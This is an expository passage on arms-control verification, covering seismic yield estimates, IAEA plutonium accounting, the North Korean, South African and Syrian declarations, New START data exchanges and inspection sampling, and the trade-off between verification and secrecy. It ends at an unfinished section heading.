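The Semipalatinsk explosion also tested the seismologists' constants. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment*, used formulas derived before the experiment and obtained 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.62 at the 95% level, or about 70 to 183 kilotons. If the seismologists had seriously misjudged the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan, the seismic and on-site results would probably have been far apart. The agreement supported their earlier conclusion that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit, although one explosion can't show how well a method works across a whole test site.

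The White House saw the experiment as an argument for CORRTEX. On the day of the second explosion, it said the method had proved effective and unintrusive and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library 1988). The Office of Technology Assessment had argued for using CORRTEX on a few calibration tests and then relying on seismology. Both methods would then have an uncertainty of about 1.3, and seismology would not require foreign crews at every large test. CORRTEX also worked poorly for small explosions and could not detect secret ones.

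Officials accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two when they negotiated the treaty, but by 1987 the administration was asking for a factor of 1.3, the figure claimed for CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment noted a widespread suspicion that the administration had chosen the standard to fit the instrument. A government should instead decide how large an undetected violation would have to be to matter, and then choose an instrument that can detect one of that size.

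The new protocol the two governments signed in June 1990 allowed both approaches. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave on site and record the explosion at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the hole and take rock samples. Each country had to announce in advance which tests it expected to exceed these levels.

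The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American scientists never used the new procedures on a Soviet explosion.

### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to find bias and random error in a different kind of measurement. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. They measure success against the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) gives these values:

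| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods, but a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts plutonium from the liquid. The operator has to estimate how much there is from volumes, weights and chemical samples. At the end of each accounting period, the operator closes a *material balance*:

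material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 560 kg at the end, 40 kg are unaccounted for. That is five significant quantities of 8 kg each, but it may be only measurement error. The IAEA's own standard for measuring plutonium in reprocessing plants is 1%, and an error of that size on 8,000 kg a year is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

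Suppose that this 1% is the standard deviation of a random error, and that inspectors will accept one false alarm in every twenty balances. They would then raise the alarm at a shortfall of about 132 kg. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the balance alone to have a 95% chance of exposing the theft. Taking 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors therefore can't tell from a small shortfall, or from a balance of zero, whether anyone diverted material.

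Inspectors first try to improve the measurements by weighing containers and analysing samples themselves, then comparing the results with the operator's. They can also ask for more frequent balances. A monthly balance covers about 667 kg, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg, although errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the equipment add to this. A sudden removal of 30 kg is much easier to notice in a monthly balance than in a yearly one.

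Someone who takes a little plutonium each month is harder to catch, because inspectors have to add the monthly balances back together. If the monthly errors are random and independent, they partly cancel and come to about 23 kg over a year. If an instrument always reads 1% too high, the errors add up to the full 80 kg. Inspectors therefore look for shortfalls that recur from month to month, and operators check their instruments against reference samples with known plutonium content.

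No material balance at a large plant can be precise enough by itself, so inspectors also use seals and cameras to check that nobody removes material by a route the accounts don't cover. Chemical traces can reveal problems too, as they did with North Korea's first declaration in 1992. If a shortfall is too large to attribute to measurement error, inspectors review the records, request new measurements and ask the operator to explain it.

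Resolving a discrepancy can be slow and expensive. By 1994, a discrepancy of about 70 kg, almost nine significant quantities, had built up at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. The operator believed most of it was dust stuck inside the sealed boxes where workers handled the plutonium, but its instruments could not measure the dust accurately. At the IAEA's insistence, the operator dismantled and cleaned equipment to recover the material, and by late 1996 the discrepancy had fallen below 10 kg.

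## How the first declaration sets a baseline

Every material balance starts from an opening stock. The government declares the first one, and each later one is the previous period's closing stock. The initial figures for missiles and chemical weapons also come from the government. A mistake in the first declaration carries forward. If a state declares 490 missiles when it has 500, and then reports every later change accurately, its declared total will stay ten too low for as long as the treaty lasts, even though each report agrees with the one before.

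### What the New START parties handed over

The New START negotiators wrote the categories of data into the treaty's protocol, so neither government could leave out an awkward one when the time came to report. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives two deadlines:

- Within 45 days of signature, by 23 May 2010, each side had to supply diagrams of its sites.
- Within 45 days of entry into force, by 22 March 2011, each side had to supply the full data, along with photographs of any type of weapon for which it had provided none under START.

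The diagrams were due long before the treaty entered into force because the parties had agreed to apply this part of it provisionally. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, the whole exchange could not begin until ratification.

All the New START data had to describe a single day, 5 February 2011, when the treaty entered into force. Otherwise a missile that moved between two bases during the 45 days could have appeared at both or at neither. Bombers move more often than missiles, so the database recorded a home base for each one. A bomber visiting another airfield was "located" there but still "based" at its own. The database also listed American bombers awaiting conversion or elimination in Arizona under their home bases until crews had finished the work.

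The treaty listed each side's existing types of missiles and bombers, and both governments agreed that these lists were complete on the day they signed. The American list included the Peacekeeper and Minuteman II missiles because some of their silos still existed.

The State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, 2011) gives the first totals. Russia was already below the warhead ceiling, which it had seven years to meet, while the United States still had to remove 250 warheads.

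### Agreed figures and declared figures

Under New START, each government declared what it had, and the other could send inspectors to check the data rather than accept it on trust.

SALT II took a different approach. In a memorandum of 18 June 1979, which FAS (1979), the Federation of American Scientists, has put online, the two governments "agree" how many weapons each had on 1 November 1978. On the same day, each also declared separately what it possessed at signature. The main figures were:

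| | US, agreed for Nov. 1978 | US, declared June 1979 | Soviet, agreed for Nov. 1978 | Soviet, declared June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| – for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| – for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
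| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |

The agreed figures settled how much each side would have to cut. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers in all, which was 104 above the treaty's first ceiling of 2,400 and 254 above the ceiling of 2,250 planned for the end of 1981. The United States had 2,284 and would have had to remove only 34. With both signatures under the numbers, neither government could easily reopen the question when the dismantling began. (It never did begin under SALT II, because the treaty remained unratified.)

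A joint figure also shows whether the two sides read the definitions the same way. If American satellites had found 1,398 Soviet silos and Soviet officials had listed 1,380, the negotiators would have known they disagreed about 18 and could have found out why before signing. They did disagree about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the United States had wanted to discuss as a possible heavy bomber. The agreed Soviet total of 156 left it out, and Leonid Brezhnev separately confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year.

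According to the treaty history hosted by FAS, the United States neither required nor relied on the Soviet data for verification. It wanted the shared database so that both sides would apply the treaty consistently.

A government that agrees to a baseline risks endorsing a figure that later turns out to be false. If the United States had discovered twenty more Soviet launchers in old photographs, Soviet officials could have replied that the Americans had already accepted the total. This risk was small for silos, which satellites could count. It would have been much larger for the warheads inside New START's missiles, so it made sense to leave those figures open to challenge. However, this meant that the two governments could begin reductions without having agreed on their starting numbers.

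Before SALT II, the Soviet Union did not give figures on its own forces even to the people negotiating limits on them. The delegations in the first round of talks used American estimates, and the 1972 agreement froze the construction of ICBM launchers without stating how many either side had. In SALT II the Americans insisted on an agreed database, and the Soviet delegation eventually provided official numbers. American accounts of the talks often quote the delegation's head, Vladimir Semenov, as saying that handing over the data had repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

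American intelligence probably learned little from the numbers, but the Soviet government was accountable for their accuracy because it had supplied them. An error in an American estimate of Soviet forces would not have meant that anyone in Moscow had lied.

### How samples contradicted North Korea's report

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its agreement to accept inspections took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA its initial report, a list of the nuclear material that the agency would safeguard. Inspectors arrived the same month to verify that the list was correct and assess whether it was complete, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

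The inspectors concentrated on about 100 grams of plutonium, roughly one-eightieth of a significant quantity. North Korean officials said they had extracted all of it in a single campaign in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods out of a small reactor at Yongbyon. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the inspectors tested this account. They sampled the plutonium and the radioactive waste from its extraction. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples.

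The wipes made it possible to date the work. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After t years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is roughly:

2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If North Korea had purified plutonium only in the spring of 1990, every sample from the summer of 1992 should have given a ratio slightly above 0.10. The IAEA's results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

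The plutonium North Korea presented also did not match the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore contain the same share, but the share in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the presented plutonium, so North Korea must have processed other rods as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium in total.

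North Korean officials replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had become mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation in the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies. It could not explain the residue in the glove boxes, where workers handle the finished product, because old waste in a tank does not change that residue.

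The samples showed that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. The undeclared plutonium might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. The inspectors needed to examine the rest of the waste to determine the amount, and satellite photographs suggested where that waste was.

One set of photographs showed an outdoor structure with the pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. Later photographs showed it covered with earth and landscaping. Another set showed a two-storey building near the plutonium plant and, between them, trenches that might have held pipes. Workers later piled earth around the lower storey, so the building appeared to have only one storey. Inspectors visited it in September 1992, before they had seen the photographs,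 and noticed no basement.

When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused. It said both sites were military and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. The IAEA answered that a site's military status did not exempt it from inspection and that its own samples had already raised doubts about the report. The satellite photographs alone would have been weaker grounds for a search, since they showed suspicious construction but no plutonium.

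The IAEA's board demanded access on 25 February 1993. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended its withdrawal in June. On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and reported the case to the UN Security Council. The board based its finding on North Korea's refusal to give access to information and sites, and did not determine how much plutonium was missing. Albright, drawing on intelligence as well as inspections, estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium. He warned that such estimates could be too high because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

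The fuel in the reactor was the one remaining source of evidence. North Korea said that almost all the original fuel had been inside since 1986. Inspectors could have tested this by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions, because replacement rods would have shown less irradiation. In May 1994, operators began unloading the reactor without the safeguards measures the IAEA had requested. They offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond, but by then nobody could have determined each rod's original position in the reactor. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

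### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's production

South Africa made highly enriched uranium for more than a decade and used it to build six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its initial report to the IAEA listed the nuclear material, but the government did not reveal that it had built weapons until March 1993. A report can therefore be complete under a safeguards agreement and still omit what other governments most want to know, because the agreement requires a state to declare what material it has, not how it used that material in the past.

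The enrichment plant had closed in 1990, so inspectors could no longer measure its output. They used its operating records to draw up a material balance for uranium-235 and calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced.

The calculation is sensitive to small errors. Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 710 kg of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.45% uranium-235 on average, it holds about 450 kg, which leaves 260 kg for the product. If the true average is 0.42%, the product should contain another 30 kg, more than the significant quantity of 25 kg. A slightly inaccurate record of the waste could hide enough material for a bomb, or make an honest declaration look false.

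South Africa let the inspectors visit the sites they asked to see, and gave them records and access to people who had worked in the programme. The IAEA concluded that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made, and it found no evidence that anything was missing. This did not prove that the declaration was complete, but most governments considered the question settled.

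North Korea had made a similar offer in May 1992, when it invited IAEA officials to visit any site, but it withdrew the offer once they asked to see the waste stores. The IAEA's inspectors had strong laboratory evidence that contradicted the declaration, but they lacked the operating history they needed to calculate a corrected total.

### Syria's amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, verified the destruction of all of them and of 27 declared production facilities. Yet the Syrian government used sarin again in 2017, in Khan Shaykhun (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).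 The declared chemicals had left the country in 2014, so Syria must have kept others back or acquired more.

Bashar al-Assad's government amended its initial chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). A treaty has to allow amendments, because a government that finds an old shell in a bunker should have every reason to report it. But a government can abuse that allowance by admitting only what inspectors have already found. After 20 amendments, Syria's latest version deserved less trust than a first declaration with a few honest errors.

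Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government began opening sites to the OPCW in March 2025. Syria had originally declared 26 locations. In 2025 the OPCW estimated, based partly on years of work by its own assessment team, that more than 100 other locations might have played a part in the programme (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Says More Than 100 Chemical Sites Remain in Syria*).

By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these locations and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four. They had also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counted 26 outstanding issues since 2014, only seven of them resolved, and concluded that the declaration still could not "be considered as accurate and complete".

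Syria amended the declaration again in June 2026, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. A UN official told the Security Council that in August an OPCW team confirmed that the stocks it inspected matched the new entries and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (UN, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The bombs were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014.

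In July the OPCW's executive council restored the voting rights Syria had lost in 2021. AP (2026) describes this as a reward for cooperation. The original decision had required Syria to resolve every outstanding issue first, but in November 2025 the member states allowed the council to take progress into account instead. Restoring the rights therefore doesn't mean the OPCW considers Syria's declaration complete.

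Syria's declaration may never be complete. Its ambassador to the OPCW told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration". Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the foreign minister said in October that his government had handed over more than 100,000 documents, but that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed others. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served the weapons programme. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW then announced it would pause deployments to Syria in December for lack of money, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution.

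### What a baseline can prove

A single rocket at an unlisted site proves a declaration incomplete. A baseline also lets inspectors detect later losses. If a bomb they have counted in a Syrian store disappears, they can compare the stock with the list and ask where it went. They had no such inventory for 75 undeclared cylinders that vanished from a site near Aleppo, and in May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for Syria to finish investigating.

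An inspection that finds nothing proves much less than one that finds weapons. If inspectors visit 20 of 100 suspected sites at random, and five of the 100 hold weapons, they have a 32% chance of missing all five. If only one site holds weapons, the chance of missing it is 80%. Visiting all 100 would remove this uncertainty, provided that the inspectors recognised what they saw, but it would reveal nothing about sites that were not on the list.

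## How declared data are kept current and checked

A baseline quickly goes out of date as missiles leave factories, go into silos, come out for repair and fly in tests. Under New START, the United States and Russia therefore reported most changes to each other within days, exchanged the whole database every six months, and let inspectors compare parts of it with real missiles.

### One missile from factory to test launch

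The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out most of the reporting rules. A hypothetical Russian missile, a solid-fuelled ICBM built at Votkinsk in 2015, illustrates how the reporting worked.

Russia sends a 48-hour notice before the missile leaves the factory. The notice gives the missile's type, the plant's name and coordinates, and the missile's *unique identifier*, a serial number that no other missile shares. Every missile and bomber under the treaty has one.

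Under New START, a missile became an accountable item when it left the plant. It had to reach another declared site within 30 days, and a further notice reported its arrival. It did not yet count toward the treaty's three totals, because spare missiles were tracked but their number was not limited.

In June a crew loads the missile into an empty launcher. The missile now counts as deployed and adds one to Russia's total, which may not exceed 700. Russia has five days to report the change, giving the date, place and identifier. If the missile carries four reentry vehicles, Russia's warhead total also rises by four that day. The parties exempted changes in warhead numbers from the five-day rule, so the United States learns of the increase from the next six-monthly update.

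The updates described each side's forces on 1 March and 1 September and were due within 30 days. They replaced the entire database, including entries that had not changed. For warheads, they gave a national total, separate totals for ICBMs and SLBMs, and a figure for each missile base.

When a missile is taken out of its launcher for maintenance, its warheads drop out of the deployed total, although they still exist and may be back within weeks. Movements like this account for much of the change in the published figures. The number of deployed American warheads fell by 100 between September 2020 and March 2021, to 1,357. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) attributes this to launchers going in and out of maintenance rather than to a real reduction.

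Finally, Russia fires the missile in a test, which removes it from the count. Russia could also have removed it by burning its first stage on the ground, in a *static firing*, or by destroying it under one of the treaty's elimination procedures. In 2024, the United States launched three missiles, static-fired six and eliminated five, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*.

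### Checking one set of data against another

The two governments sent these messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had agreed in 1987 to create. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. All notices used Greenwich Mean Time, which avoided arguments about when a five-day deadline had passed, since Russia spans many time zones.

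According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides had exchanged 21,727 notifications, about six a day, and carried out 328 inspections by early 2021. The inspection total is final because no inspections took place after March 2020. Both sides continued to send notifications until February 2023. If they continued at the pace of the six months before March 2021, when they exchanged nearly 860, the total was about 25,000 by February 2023.

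The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them over nine years. They carried out 328, so both governments probably used almost all of their inspections until the pandemic.

Because the notices and the six-monthly updates covered the same missiles, analysts could check them against each other. Suppose the March database lists 40 missiles at a base, and notices over the next six months report three arrivals and two departures. The September database should list 41. If it lists 43, at least one notice is missing or wrong, and the Americans know which base to ask about before sending inspectors.

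Identifiers make this test stricter, because the September list has to contain 41 particular missiles. They also help inspectors tell whether a missile seen at one base on Monday is the same one seen at another base on Thursday. Inspectors who read a serial number that isn't in the database have found an undeclared missile, and if the number belongs to a missile that Russia reported firing in a test last year, they have found a false report.

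The bookkeeping can't reveal missiles that a government left out of its baseline and never reports. It is also a weak check on warheads, because no notices record changes in their number between updates. If a base has the same missiles in March and September but reports 120 warheads and then 132, the Americans can't trace the extra twelve to any event, so they have to look inside the missiles to check the count.

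### Opening one missile

Under New START, each side could make up to ten *Type One* inspections a year to check declared data at the other's bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and bombers. The inspectors named a base at short notice, and the hosts listed how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them and compare the total with the declared number.

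Counting the warheads on one missile tells inspectors nothing about the others at the base. The count is more useful when the inspectors also have a list, because the hosts must declare the number of warheads on every missile before they know which one the inspectors will choose. To hide extra warheads, the hosts would have to write down false numbers for some missiles and hope the inspectors pick others.

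The hosts could avoid this risk by giving the true numbers on the day. But the figures for the base would then be higher than in the last update, and other inspections might find the same increase. The hosts could reply that loads had changed since the update, which the treaty permitted as long as the national total stayed within 1,550. Inspections at a single base therefore tested the figures for its missiles much better than they tested the national total.

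Suppose that one Russian missile in ten carries more warheads than declared. A single random check has a 10% chance of finding such a missile and a 90% chance of missing. Ten independent checks all miss with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. In general, if a share q of the missiles is misdeclared and inspectors make n checks, the chance of finding at least one is:

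1 − (1 − q)^n

The share depends on how the cheating government spreads its extra warheads. Suppose it has 450 missiles and wants to hide 90 warheads on them:

| Where the 90 extra warheads are | Missiles misdeclared | One check | Ten checks | Fifty checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on each of 90 missiles | 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Two on each of 45 missiles | 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
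| Five on each of 18 missiles | 4% | 4% | 34% | 87% |

A careful cheat would put the extra warheads on as few missiles as possible. This requires missiles with plenty of unused room, which Russia probably had. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that several Russian ICBM types are thought to have carried fewer warheads than they could, to keep Russia within the treaty limits. But the cheat would have to avoid detection every year, and after five years of ten checks a year, even the most concentrated scheme in the table has an 87% chance of discovery.

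These figures assume that every missile is equally likely to be chosen, that the hosts can't influence the choice, and that nobody can correct a missile between the announcement of an inspection and the count. Short notice made such corrections harder, as did a rule that the hosts had to stop moving missiles at the base once the inspectors had named it.

The 65% figure also assumes that all ten inspections include a missile. But visits to bomber bases came out of the same quota, and bombers normally carried no weapons to count. If two of the ten visits go to bomber bases, the chance falls to 57%.

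The chance of detection also depends on whether the inspections are independent. Suppose the 45 misdeclared missiles are all the missiles at one base, and the country has ten bases of equal size. Inspectors who visit each base once are certain to find a misdeclared missile, while inspectors who choose one base at random and visit it ten times have only a 10% chance. A planned rotation can therefore do better than ten independent random visits, though a host who can predict the rotation can move the extra warheads before inspectors arrive.

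### Why a 65% chance can be enough

A government considering cheating has to weigh a 35% chance of getting through the first year against what it would lose if discovered. If it values the extra warheads at G and the loss from exposure at L, cheating brings a net gain on average only if G is greater than 0.65 × L. With the 18-missile scheme, G only has to be greater than 0.34 × L.

For 90 warheads, G is probably small, because they would add less than 6% to a force of 1,550. The loss from exposure could be much larger, because the United States could respond by loading warheads from its own reserve. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that American submarines alone could realistically take another 400 to 500. The State Department told Congress that the risk of detection could deter Russia from making false declarations.

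This reasoning applies only to a government that wants to cheat in secret and keep the treaty. A government that openly refuses inspections runs no risk that an inspector will open a missile that reveals a violation. It faces political consequences for refusing, but may decide to accept them.

### How the United States lost the Russian data

The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020, but notices and updates continued. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists judged that these, together with satellites, had provided adequate verification in the meantime. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart inspections and Russia refused, according to NTI.

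On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and stopped sending data and notifications the same day. Vladimir Putin had cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also blames the way some parts of the treaty had been carried out. (Russia had long objected to how the United States converted some of its launchers.)

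The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its own data update for 1 March 2023 and, from 1 June, its notifications. It described both steps as lawful countermeasures, meaning that Russia's breach entitled it to withhold information it would otherwise have had to provide. Russia said it would still announce missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires.

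Russia's last update described its forces on 1 September 2022. It declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* says American officials still had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. They thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it "by a small number during portions of 2024". They could not determine that Russia had complied throughout the year and called this a serious compliance concern, but they did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

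The officials said that without the six-monthly declarations they lacked a treaty baseline for assessing Russia's warheads. The figure of 1,549 was by then more than a year old, and ordinary maintenance can change the total by dozens. Suppose Russia stands at 1,549 when a submarine returns from a long overhaul with 16 missiles carrying four warheads each. The submarine adds 64 warheads, so Russia stays within the limit of 1,550 only if crews elsewhere have already taken at least 63 out of service. A delay of a few weeks at another base would put Russia over the limit unintentionally.

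With notifications, American analysts would have learned within five days which missiles Russia had loaded into or removed from launchers. The next update would have listed the number of warheads at each base, and inspectors could have checked some of those numbers. Even then, analysts would not have known the exact total every day. The State Department acknowledged that full Russian cooperation "would not have eliminated all uncertainty".

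The State Department reached a similar conclusion in a January 2026 report, which estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded New START's limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026). This may be the last such report. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* explains that the Senate required one every year, along with an annual certification that American satellites and other systems could adequately monitor Russian compliance, but only while the treaty was in force.

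The public has also lost a source of data. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, used to draw on treaty declarations for its figures on deployed weapons and now has to rely on estimates. Even the Congressional Research Service depends on private estimates. Its *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, written after the treaty expired, cites the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 figure of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. The Federation, unlike the treaty, counts weapons stored at bomber bases, so its figure does not show that Russia broke the treaty's limit of 1,550.

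### What satellites could and could not replace

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, has said that American intelligence can tell without Russian help whether Russia is breaking its promises, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. The findings for 2024 partly support her. American officials had no Russian data and no inspectors that year but ruled out a large breach with high confidence. The Federation of American Scientists says the officials' suspicion of a small excess also came from national technical means.

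Satellites can replace declarations better for some limits than for others. Deep Cuts, a group of American, German and Russian arms-control specialists, judges that the United States and Russia can probably use satellites to monitor New START's limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers and bombers. The group has less confidence in monitoring the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads without notifications and inspections, because satellite images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

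The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could use spare room on its existing missiles to add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines, without building more launchers. Together that is around 40% of the old limit. An increase of this size would take a long time and involve work at many bases. American intelligence would probably notice it well before it was finished, but an increase of fifty warheads would be much easier to miss.

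The declared data were therefore most useful for detecting small and medium-sized changes. Whether such changes matter depends partly on the purpose of verification. Fifty warheads would make little difference to a nuclear war between countries with more than a thousand each, but checking compliance with a treaty limit of 1,550 requires a more exact count. After February 2023, the United States could tell only whether the other side's arsenal was roughly unchanged.

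The data also helped military planners, who have to prepare for forces that don't exist yet. The Congressional Research Service reports that General John Hyten, as head of US Strategic Command, valued New START because it gave the US a view of Russian forces and made their future size predictable. Without regular figures, planners are more likely to assume the worst and ask for more weapons.

Some researchers want to make better use of satellites now that neither side will admit inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which governments would use national or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track their bombers. That could support a limit on launchers, but a limit on loaded warheads would need further verification unless the parties returned to START's attribution rule.

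Russia currently has the same problem with American missiles. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov promised in February that Russia would respect the expired limits only as long as the United States did. According to RFE/RL's *New START*, a State Department official said days later that he knew of no such agreement and that the limits no longer bound the United States. To tell whether the United States is respecting the limits, Russia has to judge how many warheads American missiles carry. The 400 deployed American ICBMs carry one each, and about half could carry three. If crews loaded two more onto each of those missiles, the United States would have about 400 more deployed warheads, but Russian satellite images would still show the same 400 occupied silos.

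## How parties share data without giving away secrets

American officials needed New START's database of Russian bases, missiles and warheads to judge Russia's compliance, but the same list would have helped anyone planning to attack those bases.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that the monitoring needed to detect cheating can also reveal military secrets. They model a bargain between a state that could secretly arm and another that would monitor it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain more from attacking or building up its own forces than from keeping the deal.

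Inspectors might, for example, need to visit at least ten bases a year to deter cheating. If the host believes that seeing six bases would teach inspectors enough about its air defences to defeat them, it will allow at most five visits, and no number will suit both sides. If the bases hold few secrets besides the missiles, the host might tolerate fifteen visits, and the two sides can agree on any number from ten to fifteen.

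In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military use. Even if the temptation to cheat were very strong, the host could keep allowing more inspection until the other side would notice any cheating at once.

States can also avoid having to reveal secrets by limiting only what satellites or spies can see, as most Cold War agreements did. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor through espionage, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker.

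### When permitted and banned work share a site

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worst where inspectors have to enter places full of other secrets, or where banned work looks much like permitted work. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on making bombs from them. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, often civilian ones. Bomb-making is quick, could happen at many military bases, and looks much like testing ordinary explosives. To enforce a ban on bomb-making, inspectors would therefore have to search far more places, most of which would contain secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons.

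Biology raises a similar difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks closely enough to rule out weapons may also learn commercially valuable details, such as how the company makes its vaccine.

A state with no banned weapons might still obstruct inspectors, as Iraq did after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to resist the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a fear that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and in 2002 they concluded that the programmes continued. Iraq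 may also have had another motive for resisting, since it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic sceptics are hard to satisfy because the inspections that would convince them would reveal too much about the other side. This doesn't fully explain why the Threshold Test Ban Treaty wasn't ratified until 1990. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union exposed few Soviet secrets, yet a dispute over whether they could verify compliance well enough helped delay ratification.

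### What New START kept confidential

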